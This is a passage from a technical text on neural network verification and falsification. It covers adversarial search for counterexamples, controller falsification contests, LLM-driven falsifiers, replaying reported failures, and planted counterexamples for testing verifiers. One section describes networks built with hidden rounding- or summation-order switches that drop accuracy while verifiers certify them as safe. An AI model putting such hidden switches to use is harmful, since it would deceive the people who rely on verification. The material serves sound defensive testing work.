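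Mixed-integer programming (MIP) does this for larger networks. It finds the lowest value of an expression when some variables can be any number and others must be whole numbers. Suppose a unit receives a number z between l and u and returns y. The program adds a switch s, which is 0 or 1, and four conditions: y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·s and y ≤ z − l·(1 − s). These force y to equal z when s = 1 (the unit is on) and 0 when s = 0 (the unit is off). Given enough time, a MIP solver finds the lowest margin in the whole box, but there can be so many combinations of switch settings that a general-purpose solver takes hours even on a small network.

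In *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (2022), Zhang, Wang and colleagues built a faster search from parts of a verifier. It arranges the combinations of active and inactive ReLU units as a tree, fixing one more unit at each level. For each branch, α,β-CROWN computes a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, the branch contains no counterexample and the search drops it. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) points out that a failed gradient attack can't rule out a branch.

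A verifier usually splits the branch with the worst limit first, which produces a wide, shallow tree. That suits a proof, which has to cover every branch. Counterexamples lie at the bottom of the tree, so Zhang and colleagues go down quickly. Their program fixes eight units at a time, which splits each branch into 256 smaller ones. It then picks some of these at random, favouring those with the most negative limits, and repeats. A MIP solver searches the promising branches, where the problem is much smaller because many units are already fixed.

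The program also uses the near misses from PGD, the points where the margin is small but still positive. If a unit is in the same state at all the near misses, the program can fix it in that state, which shrinks the problem further. The program can also start from a single near miss, keep most units in their states at that point, and let the solver change those whose states differ between near misses.

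Zhang and colleagues tested this on cases that other methods had failed to settle. For each network, they started with 10,000 test images and ran two kinds of PGD, each with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts, followed by AutoAttack. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the images for which these attacks had found no counterexample. The table covers the images that α,β-CROWN couldn't prove safe. Both searches had a time limit of one hour per image, and the times are averages over the cases that finished within the limit.

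| Network | Unsettled images | Failures found by MIP | Failures found by branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 47 | 20 (66 s) | 20 (36 s) |
| MNIST B | 616 | 20 (2,210 s) | 32 (167 s) |
| CIFAR C | 151 | 3 (989 s) | 3 (55 s) |
| CIFAR D | 265 | 1 (867 s) | 1 (96 s) |
| CIFAR E | 914 | 3 (1,852 s) | 6 (108 s) |
| CIFAR F | 1,207 | 9 (938 s) | 26 (66 s) |

The new search found 88 failures that hundreds of restarts had missed, while MIP found 56. The new search was also usually much faster, but it left 97% of the 3,200 images unsettled, and these results don't show how many of those have counterexamples.

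Most of the gain came from the near misses. On MNIST B, the downward search alone found 6 failures, and adding the upward search raised the total to 31. So PGD was useful even on images where it had failed, because it had found good places to search.

The method takes minutes where PGD takes seconds, and it only suits networks small enough for a verifier. Zhang and colleagues recommend it for cases where faster attacks find no counterexample, and they have since built it into α,β-CROWN.

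### When attacking first saves time

Let p be the chance that the requirement is false, d the chance that the attack finds a counterexample if there is one, a the cost of the attack and v the cost of the proof attempt. Going straight to the verifier costs v. Attacking first costs

a + (1 − p·d)·v,

because the verifier has to run only if the attack finds nothing. Attacking first therefore pays when a is less than p·d·v. With p = 0.4, d = 0.9, a = 2 seconds and v = 100 seconds, the expected cost is 2 + 0.64 × 100 = 66 seconds instead of 100. The attack would be worth running even if it took 35 seconds.

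These values of p and d are realistic for the 2026 contest as a whole. In the main track, 37% of the questions the winner settled were violations. On the benchmarks where SuperSimple has results, the winner found 1,087 violations and SuperSimple found 93% as many, so d was about 0.93. But more than half of those violations came from the sentence-classification benchmark, where SuperSimple found every one. Without that benchmark, d falls to 0.81.

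Individual benchmarks vary far more. On one, the winner proved all 194 requirements, so any time spent on attacks was wasted. On another, where the designers had hidden counterexamples, the winner found 45 violations and SuperSimple found none. An engineer with a new network doesn't know p or d in advance and has to estimate them from similar problems.

The rule also makes several simplifications:

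- It uses one value of v for true and false requirements. Only the false ones matter for the saving, and a verifier may refute those quickly by itself. If it needs just 10 seconds for them, the attack has to cost less than 3.6 seconds.
- It charges the full cost of the attack every time, although a successful attack stops early.
- It assumes that the verifier always reaches an answer. If the verifier would have timed out, a successful attack saves time and also settles a question that would have stayed open.
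- It assumes that the two run one after the other. Agate, another contest entry, runs them in parallel.
- It ignores any help that a failed attack gives to later work, such as the near misses that Zhang and colleagues use.

The same rule applies to a second attack, but p has to be updated first. In the example, the requirement is false and the first attack misses it with probability 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, and the attack finds nothing with probability 0.64. The chance that the requirement is false is now 0.04/0.64, or about 6%. If a second attack would catch half of the remaining failures, it saves time on average only if it takes less than about 3 seconds. A branch-and-bound attack that takes a minute or more is far too slow here, but it can be worth running when the proof would take hours or has already failed.

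## Searching for controller failures in simulation

A neural network that controls a machine works in a loop. Sensors measure the machine, which engineers call the plant. The controller acts on these measurements, which changes what the sensors measure next. A requirement such as "the car stays below 120 for its first 20 seconds" concerns the whole loop, so an attack on the network alone can't show whether it holds. The plant may still meet the requirement after a bad output from the controller, or many small errors may add up to a failure.

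Engineers usually look for these failures by running a simulator. Many plant models are C++ programs or diagrams in Simulink, a graphical simulation tool, and some include parts from outside suppliers. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, point out that these languages lack a clear formal meaning and that some of the parts can't be inspected. A proof requires equations and PGD requires gradients, but a simulator of this kind provides only the outputs for given inputs.

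When the equations are available, some tools can prove a requirement for every run that begins in a given set of states. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four of these tools on 12 benchmarks with neural controllers. The starting sets can be very small, as in one benchmark where a car's x-coordinate starts between 9.5 and 9.55. These tools also look for failures. On most benchmarks, CORA runs random simulations first and attempts a proof only if none of them fails, and CROWN-Reach includes a falsifier that samples runs.

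### The search loop

Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, illustrate the search with AT1, the rule that the car in the automatic transmission benchmark must stay below 120 for its first 20 seconds. The search has five steps:

1. Describe the input with a few numbers. The throttle and brake can change at any instant, which leaves too many possibilities to search directly. The engineer therefore sets the throttle at seven evenly spaced moments in a 50-second run and the brake at three, and joins these control points with smooth curves. An input is now a list of ten numbers.
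2. Simulate the car with that input.
3. Compute the margin from the recorded signals. For AT1, it is 120 minus the highest speed in the first 20 seconds.
4. Give the margin to an optimiser, which proposes the next ten numbers.
5. Stop at the first margin that is zero or negative, or when the budget of simulations runs out.

With the brake off and full throttle at the first three control points but none afterwards, the car's speed peaks at 119.6, so the margin is 0.4. With full throttle at all seven points, the speed reaches 120.2 and the requirement fails. The fourth control point, at second 25, affects the result even though the requirement ends at second 20, because the throttle in the first run is already falling towards zero after second 17.

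S-TaLiRo and Breach, two toolboxes from around 2010, established this approach, and many current falsifiers build on them. Ψ-TaLiRo is a Python version of S-TaLiRo, ARIsTEO and ATheNA extend S-TaLiRo, and ForeSee runs on top of Breach.

Researchers usually measure how much computation a search requires by counting its simulations. A single simulation of some industrial models takes hours. At one hour each, 1,500 simulations would take about two months.

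### Choosing the control points

The control points determine which failures the search can find. If there are too few, the list of numbers may not be able to represent a failing input, but too many make the search space much larger.

Breach's results in the 2019 falsification contest show how much the input format matters. Its entry first tried up to 64 inputs in which every control point was at its lowest or highest value, then tried other points spread across the input space, and finally ran a local search from the best ones. Ernst and colleagues report that with three control points for the throttle and two for the brake, it found a violation of AT1 in all 50 runs, after 11 simulations each time. When the rules fixed the input format, allowing a change every five seconds, it found none in 50 runs. A likely reason is that five control points have only 32 combinations of extreme values,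 while the 20 in a 50-second simulation have about a million.

The shape of the input signal also affects whether a search finds a failure, and how quickly. Ψ-TaLiRo's contest results come from two search methods, ConBO-LS and Part-X. When the inputs were smooth curves, neither method found a violation of the rule about staying in first gear in any of ten runs. When the inputs jumped from one constant level to another, both found one in every run, after 10 and 13 simulations on average. Sudden changes of throttle probably make it easier to force an early gear change. But for the same rule applied to second gear, both methods needed about six simulations with smooth curves and nearly 70 with jumps, so an engineer who finds no failure with one input format has reason to try another.

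### Methods that try whole inputs

The simplest method draws every control point at random and ignores the margins. Its success depends on the fraction of inputs that fail. If 1% do, 300 simulations find a failure 95% of the time. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* uses this fraction, estimated from random simulations, to measure how hard a problem is.

Simulated annealing, which ATheNA uses, starts from one input and makes random changes to it. It accepts any change that lowers the margin, and accepts a change that raises the margin by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the search. A change that raises the margin by 2 has a 61% chance of acceptance when T is 4 and a 2% chance when T is 0.5. The search can therefore escape a local minimum early on, and later it rarely accepts changes that raise the margin much.

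CMA-ES, the optimiser inside ForeSee, instead draws a group of inputs from a bell-shaped distribution, simulates them all, and moves the distribution towards those with the lowest margins. It also stretches the distribution in directions that have lowered the margin. For example, if more throttle and less brake together lower the margin, later groups vary more along that combination.

Bayesian optimisation uses more computation to choose each input, which makes sense when simulations are slow. It fits a statistical model to the margins found so far, and the model gives a predicted margin and an uncertainty for every untried input. It then simulates an input where the margin is likely to be low or the model's uncertainty is high. ConBO-LS begins with 100 sampled inputs and searches for violations of all of a system's requirements together, so a simulation run for one requirement also provides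 information about the others. Part-X divides the input space into regions and keeps splitting those it can't yet classify, which also lets it estimate how much of the space fails.

### Building an input during the run

The methods above choose the whole input before the simulation starts. Other methods choose it piece by piece, using the fact that later inputs can't affect earlier behaviour.

In tree search, each branch is a choice of input for the next stretch of time. The program returns more often to early choices that have led to low margins, but sometimes tries others. FalStar, a 2019 contest entry, used such a tree with an ordinary optimiser underneath. Its successor, ForeSee, builds its tree from the parts of the formula instead of stretches of time, as described earlier.

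Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, to choose actions that earn a high reward. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes how to use it to search for inputs that break requirements that must always hold. At each time step, the agent receives the system's output and a reward based on the requirement, then picks the next input. If the finished run breaks the requirement, the search stops. Otherwise, the agent starts another run using what it has learned.

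Because the agent reacts during the simulation, it can succeed on its first attempt. In 2019 the reinforcement-learning tool falsify broke each of the four gear rules, and a requirement for a neural controller, with one simulation in every run. It did much worse on AT1, succeeding in 17 of 50 runs with free-form inputs, and it couldn't test AT6a, which isn't an "always" rule.

CRLFal, which entered the contest in 2026, rewards the agent at every time step according to how much the system's current behaviour contributes to breaking the requirement. An ordinary margin, by contrast, can stay the same for many steps even though the car is moving towards a failure. One network chooses the inputs, and a second estimates how much reward each choice will eventually bring.

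### Searching a learned copy

If each simulation is slow, a tool can train a fast imitation of the system, called a surrogate, and search that for failures instead. It then runs the most promising input on the real simulator. If the failure doesn't appear there, the tool updates the surrogate with the new data and searches again.

ARIsTEO's surrogate predicts each output as a weighted sum of two recent outputs and two earlier inputs. FlexiFal's contest entry instead learns the margin directly, using a decision tree that splits the input space by simple tests such as "throttle in the first segment above 80". It then looks for regions where the tree predicts a negative margin. FlexiFal can also train a neural network as the surrogate and attack it with the methods of the previous section.

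FReaK, described by Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025) in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*, translates the system's state into up to 20 new quantities that change almost linearly. This lets it compute the set of states the surrogate can reach and use mixed-integer programming to find the run with the lowest margin. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) learns equations of motion from recorded runs and treats the search for a failing input as an optimal control problem.

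FalCAuN uses simulations to learn a finite-state machine that describes which state and output follow each input. To make this possible, it allows only a few input values. In the transmission benchmark, the throttle can be 0, 50 or 100 and the brake 0 or 325, with control points every two seconds. A model checker then searches the machine for a failing path. FalCAuN can reuse the machine for other requirements, but it misses failures that depend on other input values.

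### Asking a language model for inputs

GLLMPro, also new in 2026, uses a large language model as the optimiser. The prompt contains the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the margins of earlier attempts. The model, a version of GPT-5 from August 2025, returns up to eight new inputs. GLLMPro discards any that are malformed, out of range or already tried, and simulates the rest.

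The names give the language model information that an ordinary optimiser doesn't have. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues measured their effect with a similar tool, LLM-Falsifier, and a small model, GPT-5 nano. When the prompt listed the inputs only by number, the model found a violation of AT1 in nine of ten runs and needed 25.2 simulations on average. When the prompt included the formula and the names "throttle", "brake" and "speed", it succeeded every time and needed 1.4 simulations on average. It can infer before any simulation that a car goes fastest with full throttle and no braking. These benchmarks have been public for years, so its training data may also have included solutions.

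More feedback helped on harder requirements. On AT6a, where the car must reach 35 within four seconds while the engine stays below 3000, adding the names and the formula to the prompt raised the number of successful runs from seven in ten to nine. When the prompt also included the output signals and the moment that determined the margin, all ten runs succeeded, and the average number of simulations fell from 33.9 to 9.7.

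With a stronger model, GPT-5 mini, LLM-Falsifier broke six of 21 requirements on the first simulation in every run. Names help less when they don't suggest what to try. With a limit of 100 simulations, LLM-Falsifier broke a magnet controller's requirement in only one of ten runs. Random search had a limit of 1,500 but broke it in all ten runs after an average of 39 simulations. The language model took about 82 seconds per step on the transmission benchmark, so using it saves time only when simulations are also slow.

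### The 2026 contest results

Khandait and colleagues report the results of eight tools and a uniform random search. The teams ran each requirement ten times, with at most 1,500 simulations per run, and submitted their failing inputs for independent checking. In "instance 1" they could choose the shape of the input signals. In "instance 2" the rules fixed the shape, usually as a series of constant levels, which makes the search methods easier to compare.

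The table shows a selection from instance 2. The first number in each cell is how many of the ten runs found a failure, and the number in brackets is the average number of simulations in those successful runs. A dash means no result. FalCAuN is missing because it doesn't support this input format.

| Requirement | Random | ARIsTEO | ATheNA | CRLFal | FlexiFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro | ConBO-LS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
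| AT1 (road speed) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 (31) | – | 8 (473) | 10 (1) | 5 (1,132) |
| AT2 (engine speed) | 10 (19) | 10 (22) | 10 (83) | 10 (21) | 10 (64) | 7 (52) | 10 (1) | 10 (14) |
| AT54 (fourth gear) | 10 (48) | 10 (31) | 10 (119) | 10 (23) | 10 (103) | 10 (40) | 10 (161) | 10 (37) |
| AT6b (both speeds) | 10 (472) | 4 (982) | 9 (294) | 10 (53) | 10 (265) | 10 (252) | 9 (317) | 6 (782) |
| CC5 (line of cars) | 10 (37) | 10 (33) | 10 (92) | 10 (5) | 10 (450) | 10 (52) | 7 (251) | 10 (32) |
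| CCx (line of cars) | 6 (397) | 8 (231) | 3 (47) | 10 (40) | 10 (1,100) | 10 (102) | – | 10 (244) |
| NN (magnet) | 10 (277) | 10 (129) | 10 (53) | – | – | 10 (127) | 10 (158) | 10 (76) |
| SC (condenser) | – | 0 | 0 | – | – | 0 | – | 0 |

Random search did surprisingly well, finding a failure in every run for 15 of the 22 requirements with results for it. On AT6b, it succeeded in all ten runs, while four of the more elaborate methods found no failure in at least one run. Ernst and colleagues had already remarked in 2019 that many of these problems weren't very hard and that harder benchmarks were needed. Finding failures for most of these requirements is therefore weak evidence that a new method is useful, unless it also uses far fewer simulations than random search.

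AT1 was one of four requirements that random search never broke. Ten runs of random search found no failure in 15,000 simulations, while GLLMPro found one on its first simulation every time. The failing inputs are probably in a small corner of the input space. Suppose a run fails only if all four throttle levels in the first 20 seconds are in the top 5% of their range and all four brake levels are in the bottom 5%. A random input would then fail about once in 26 billion tries (0.05⁸). An optimiser can do better by raising the throttle and releasing the brake a little at a time. Part-X broke AT1 in all ten runs, after about 31 simulations on average.

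GLLMPro didn't beat random search on every requirement. On AT54 it needed more than three times as many simulations, and on CC5 it failed in three runs while random search always succeeded. CRLFal was more consistent. It found violations of 15 of its 16 requirements in every run and of the other, CC4, in eight of ten, even though each run was limited to 100 simulations. It has no results for the fuel-control, magnet or condenser benchmarks.

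The averages in brackets can mislead because they leave out failed runs. On CCx, ATheNA's average of 47 simulations looks better than ForeSee's 102, but ATheNA succeeded in only three runs. If a fraction r of runs succeed after m simulations on average, and every failed run uses the full budget B, the expected cost of repeating runs until one succeeds is

m + B(1 − r)/r.

This gives 47 + 1,500 × 0.7/0.3, or about 3,550 simulations, for ATheNA and still 102 for ForeSee. With only ten runs, the success rates are rough estimates, and a difference between eight and ten successes could easily be luck.

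### Two neural controllers

NN and SC both have neural controllers, but their results were very different. In NN, the network moves a levitating magnet to a requested position. If the magnet is off by more than a small tolerance, it must return to within that tolerance in two seconds and stay there for at least one more second. In instance 2, the input is three requested positions, each held for part of a 40-second simulation. With so few numbers to search, all six methods with results, including random search, found a failure in every run.

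SC is a steam condenser with a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs. Its pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35. The input can vary only between 3.99 and 4.01, but instance 2 divides it into 20 segments. No tool that reported results in 2026 found a violation of the pressure requirement in either instance.

The requirement is nevertheless false, at least for free-form inputs. FReaK found a violation in all ten runs in 2025, after 45 simulations on average, but didn't enter in 2026. In 2019, S-TaLiRo found a violation in all 50 runs, after about 62 simulations. It combined simulated annealing with a gradient-based local search and let the input change at uneven intervals. Someone who looked only at the 2026 results might wrongly conclude that the controller was safe.

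### Why the contest has no winner

Khandait and colleagues decline to name a winner because no tool has a clear advantage over all the others. They also find direct comparison difficult because the tools work so differently and not every team could handle every requirement or input format. Some tools need time-consuming tuning for each experiment, so the organisers accept partial entries.

Tuning also affects how to interpret the results. ATheNA, for example, uses a handwritten score for each requirement. It needed the fewest simulations on the magnet, where its score favours a low requested position at second 20. Its score for AT1 correctly favours high throttle and low braking, yet it found no failure in any run, possibly because random changes seldom push all the throttle levels close enough to their limits at once.

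FlexiFal's developers chose the size of its initial data set by trial and error, trying to keep it small while still finding failures. The reported averages don't include the simulations used for this tuning, and an engineer with a new system would have to run their own.

ConBO-LS was also limited to 1,500 simulations for all of a model's requirements together, while most tools had 1,500 for each requirement. The teams used their own computers, so the contest doesn't compare running times. A method that needs few simulations may still be slower than random search if it takes minutes to choose each one.

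### Systems that see through a camera

A few control points can describe a throttle signal, but not a camera image. A colour image of 1,000 × 600 pixels has 1.8 million numbers, each with 256 possible values. Dreossi and colleagues therefore search the vehicle and its image classifier separately, a method called compositional falsification. Their example is an emergency braking system that must keep a car at a safe distance from an obstacle.

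The method first replaces the classifier with two imaginary ones, one that is always right and one that is always wrong. Neither needs any pictures, so the search covers only the car's starting speed and its distance from the obstacle. If the car fails even when the classifier is always right, the search has found a failure that has nothing to do with the real classifier. If the car is safe even when the classifier is always wrong, mistakes in that situation don't matter. The remaining cases, where the car is safe if the classifier is always right but fails if it is always wrong, form the region of uncertainty.

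Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and must stay at least 5 metres from a stationary obstacle during a 4-second run. It needs 25 metres to stop, so with perfect vision it is safe if it starts at least 30 metres away. If the classifier never sees the obstacle, the car travels 80 metres and is safe only if it starts at least 85 metres away. The region of uncertainty at this speed is therefore 30 to 85 metres, and the classifier needs testing only on pictures from that range.

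The next step is to search the region for pictures that the real classifier gets wrong. Each mistake is then simulated in the whole system, because many are harmless. If the car starts 60 metres from the obstacle and the classifier misses the obstacle until 50 metres, the car still stops with 25 metres to spare. If the classifier misses it until 25 metres, the car stops only as it reaches the obstacle, which is a counterexample for the whole system.

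Dreossi and colleagues search the pictures by varying three features of a road scene: the other car's position across the road, its distance, and the brightness. Each is a number from 0 to 1, so the search covers a three-dimensional cube instead of 1.8 million pixel values. The search also produces only realistic scenes, whereas a pixel-by-pixel search can return images that look like noise.

One experiment tested two image classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, on pictures generated from 1,000 evenly spread points in this cube. Inception-v3 recognised the car more often. AlexNet did better when the car was in one of the two lanes than when it was in the middle of the road, which suggests that its training data had too few pictures of cars in the middle. The search also found a single picture that Inception-v3 got wrong among many similar ones that it got right.

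The method can miss failures that depend on anything outside the chosen features, such as rain or an unusual vehicle. The same research group later released VerifAI, a toolkit that lets engineers define their own features and search them with a simulator.

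## Checking that a reported failure is real

An attack or a simulation search reports an input and a margin. The report can be wrong for reasons such as a bug in the code that writes the file, a rounded number or a wrong simulator setting. Engineers should replay a reported failure before they act on it.

### Replaying the input

A replay has four steps:

1. Save the exact input. A printed decimal often has fewer digits than the number in memory, so the file should hold the stored value itself. For a controller, it also needs the starting state, the input signals and any random seed.
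2. Confirm that the input is allowed, by comparing every number with its limits.
3. Run the deployed model, with the number format and hardware that it will have in use. For a controller, run a simulator that the falsifier didn't use, or at least a fresh copy.
4. Recompute the margin from the original requirement, not from a handwritten score or a surrogate's prediction.

In the 2026 verification contest, Agate gave 955 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, according to Ladner and colleagues, and it finished last with a score of 0. Its developer attributes this partly to a last-minute bug in the code that prepares counterexamples for submission. Replaying the finished files would have exposed the bug.

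Tools in VNN-COMP 2025 were supposed to submit both the input for each counterexample and the network's output. Some outputs were missing and others differed from what the organisers computed, so the organisers discarded all the submitted outputs and ran the network on the submitted inputs instead (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

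### What a wrong answer costs

A correct answer in the contest earns 10 points, whether it is "holds" or "violated". A wrong answer loses 150 points, and "unknown" scores zero. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if its guesses are right more than 93.75% of the time.

The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so when tools disagree, the tool that answered "violated" has to prove it, and the organisers decide by replaying its input. If they accept the counterexample, every tool that answered "holds" can lose 150 points, so the results depend on how strictly the organisers check.

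### When two machines disagree

In 2025 the organisers found inputs that broke a requirement on one machine and satisfied it on another because of floating-point rounding. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. In single precision, the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. A network layer adds up many products, and different hardware may add them in different orders.

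Wu (2025) told participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that the organisers had therefore scored the contest twice. They first accepted a counterexample only if it broke the requirement in the replay with no tolerance, then rescored with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The table gives the regular-track results from Kaulen and colleagues for the top six tools.

| Tool | Wrong answers: zero tolerance / 10⁻⁶ | Score: zero tolerance / 10⁻⁶ |
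|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 / 0 | 1,566.9 / 1,600.0 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 / 17 | 1,430.2 / 1,360.1 |
| PyRAT | 0 / 2 | 1,228.4 / 1,218.5 |
| CORA | 2 / 20 | 987.2 / 954.6 |
| NNV | 0 / 19 | 796.4 / 697.3 |
| nnenum | 0 / 0 | 740.3 / 740.8 |

All the extra errors were "holds" answers that had counted as correct under the stricter check. NNV had 19 of them, lost 99 points and fell from fifth to sixth, swapping places with nnenum. The other rankings stayed the same.

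The tolerance may have caused some correct answers to be penalised. If a network's lowest margin is 5 × 10⁻⁷, the requirement holds, but a check with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ accepts the input with that margin as a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues give this as the reason for new rules in 2026. The input must now satisfy its limits exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with fixed software versions. If the output breaks the requirement without any tolerance, the counterexample counts against any tool that answered "holds". If the output falls short of breaking it by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but the other tools lose none.

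The organisers' own run also rounds its numbers, so the fixed software makes borderline verdicts repeatable without making them correct for every machine.

### Failures that a validator can't confirm

The falsification contest for controllers also has an independent validator, which checks that each submitted input stays within its range, that the run breaks the requirement, and that the reported margin agrees with the verdict. Khandait and colleagues describe several reported failures from 2026 that the validator couldn't confirm.

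One case came from a fuel-control benchmark that requires the throttle angle to stay below 61.2 degrees. ARIsTEO found failing inputs just under this limit, but the contest's file format limits the number of digits, so the export rounded the throttle angle to exactly 61.2. The validator correctly rejected the exported inputs, even though the original inputs were valid.

The validator didn't confirm some of the failures FalCAuN reported because FalCAuN evaluates formulas in discrete time, reading signals only at intervals. Suppose a car must reach a speed of 100 at some point in its first 10 seconds. If FalCAuN samples the speed every two seconds and the highest value is 99, it reports a failure, even if the car reached 101 between samples. The validator checks the run at finer intervals and finds no failure. With an "always" rule, FalCAuN can instead miss a real failure, because a brief violation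 can fall between two samples. FalCAuN can track the highest and lowest values between samples, but this doesn't prevent the problem when a formula has one time window inside another. The requirement CC4, for which the validator didn't confirm FalCAuN's results, has three nested time windows.

Other disagreements have no published explanation. Part-X reported failures in all ten runs for two fuel-control requirements, and the validator confirmed none of them. The validator also didn't confirm the failures that ARIsTEO and ATheNA reported for the magnet controller, so their success rates there are based on the teams' own runs. The organisers also plan to check the validator for bugs, since a failed replay doesn't show whether the tool or the validator is wrong.

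### Searching for a deeper failure

Borderline failures cause most rounding problems, so the practical remedy is to keep searching after finding the first failure. In the running example, the network fails from 3.4 to 3.6, and the margin at 3.4 is zero in exact arithmetic. But a computer can't store 3.4 exactly. Single precision rounds it up to about 3.4000001, where the margin is about −0.0000005, a failure. Double precision, the 64-bit format, rounds it down slightly, and the margin becomes about +0.0000000000000004, a pass. If a single-precision attack writes its input to a file as "3.4" and a double-precision program reads the file, the failure disappears.

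The slope at 3.4 is −5, so one more gradient step of 0.1 leads to 3.5, where the margin is −0.5. Both formats store 3.5 exactly and give the same result. To automate this, an engineer can change the attack's stopping test from "margin at most 0" to, say, "margin at most −0.001", and keep the best point found in case the search never reaches the new threshold. A sensible threshold is several times larger in magnitude than the biggest difference between the margins two machines compute on a sample of ordinary inputs.

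The search needs a margin that can go below zero, so an engineer using DNNF's score must switch to the margin from the min and max rules. The input should also stay slightly inside its limits. A throttle angle of 61.1 would still have been a valid counterexample after the export, provided that the car still failed there.

Sometimes there is no deeper failure. The network is then so close to the boundary between meeting and violating the requirement that the result may depend on the machine used. An engineer who needs a safe system has little reason to care whether the requirement is just met or just missed, and can treat the case as a failure or ask for a larger margin.

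### Proofs about a network that nobody runs

Rounding can also make a "holds" verdict false. A verifier usually proves a property of the network as computed in exact arithmetic, but the deployed program rounds its numbers. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds cover the exact output, and practically sound if they cover every output the deployed program can produce. They proved that theoretical soundness doesn't guarantee practical soundness, then built networks that exploit the difference.

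Each network contains a detector, a unit that adds fixed numbers. The simplest computes ω + 1 − ω, with ω = 16,777,216. As in the earlier sum, the result is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. The rest of the network uses this result as a switch. One setting leaves a handwritten-digit classifier with its normal accuracy of 98.11%, and the other reduces its accuracy to 0.11%.

Three other detectors respond to the order of addition. The hardest to catch, Order3, adds 512 ones, then adds a huge number and subtracts it again. Adding from left to right gives 512. If the huge number comes first, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. Even a verifier that widens its bounds whenever rounding occurs will allow only 512 if it adds from left to right, because that order involves no rounding.

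Szász and colleagues ran the order-sensitive networks in eight environments, combining two software libraries, two kinds of processor, and batches of one or ten images. They then tested ten configurations of eight verifiers on 100 images. A configuration passed only if it never declared any of these networks safe.

| Detector | Environments that triggered it | Verifier configurations that caught it |
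|---|---|---|
| Precision | The number format it was built for | 0 of 10 |
| Order1 | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Order2 | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order3 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

Changing the batch size was enough to switch the Order1 network's behaviour. With PyTorch on a graphics processor, its accuracy was 0.11% on single images and 98.11% on batches of ten. Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes on Order2 to luck, such as some verifiers happening to use wider limits.

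Somebody has to build such a network on purpose, and the tests don't measure how often rounding changes the verdict for an ordinary one. Nothing triggered Order3 in the environments tested. For a network from a trusted source, an engineer can have the verifier prove that the margin stays above a small positive number instead of zero, to allow for ordinary rounding. This doesn't help against a hidden switch, because its designer can make its effect as large as they like.

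Testing the deployed program is a better defence there. An accuracy of 0.11% would be obvious on any test set, although an attacker could choose a subtler change. If the program always adds numbers in the same order, a verifier can also match that order and the number format exactly. Szász and colleagues showed that simple interval bounds are then practically sound, but they don't offer a practical method for programs whose order varies.

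### Planting counterexamples to catch faulty verifiers

Verifiers also have ordinary bugs, and these are hard to notice. If one tool reports that a requirement holds and no other tool finds a counterexample, the contest counts the answer as correct. In 2023, an entry called Marabou reported every requirement as proved in a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image network. No other tool could refute this, but the results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

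To address this, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained the networks in *SoundnessBench* to have known counterexamples. For each of 26 small networks, they generated 20 random inputs and defined a box around each. In ten of the boxes, they picked a point near a corner and assigned it the wrong class. They left the other ten without an added counterexample so that developers couldn't assume every requirement was false.

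The training has two conflicting goals. One part of the loss pushes each planted point into the wrong class, but stops once that class leads by 0.01, because deeper failures are easier for attacks to find. The other part is adversarial training, which uses PGD to attack every box. Training on newly found points tended to undo what the network had learned from old ones, so Zhou and colleagues kept the points from the last 300 rounds and trained on all of them.

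They then attacked the finished networks with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and discarded every box where an attack succeeded. Of the 260 planted counterexamples, 206 remained hidden. On two networks they examined more closely, the planted points were on average less than 0.001 from a correctly classified input.

Any verifier that answers "holds" for one of these 206 boxes is wrong. Three of the tools tested did so:

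- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each gave false proofs for all ten hidden counterexamples in two networks with average pooling, at least in one of their two modes. Average pooling slides a window across an image and replaces each patch with its average. Both tools compute their limits with the same library, auto_LiRPA, which assumed that the window always moves by its own width. The developers have since fixed the bug.
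- The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for 29 of the 30 hidden counterexamples in three other networks. Its developers suspect the connection to an external solver, but the exact cause is unknown.

The first bug caused two leading verifiers to give the same wrong answer because they shared the faulty code. Cross-checking is therefore more useful when the second tool has a separate code base.

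PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, but this is limited evidence that their proofs are reliable, partly because a tool that runs out of time can't give a wrong answer. On the networks with one convolutional layer, PyRAT proved only 25% of the requirements without planted failures, compared with 47.5% for the best configuration. Either tool may also have bugs that affect only kinds of layers the benchmark doesn't contain.

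The verification contest now includes a version of SoundnessBench. According to its 2025 public description, every requirement was false. The 2026 description makes this claim about only some requirements. Another contest benchmark encodes 100 random logical formulas as networks. Only half of the formulas have a solution, so the benchmark can expose both false proofs and false alarms.

The verifier ACT uses a check that takes less work and needs no special network. It runs sampled inputs through the real network and compares the results with the limits it has computed. If a verifier computed a lower limit of 0.2 for the running example's margin on inputs between 3 and 4, a single run at 3.5 would reveal the error.

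### From the simulator to the machine

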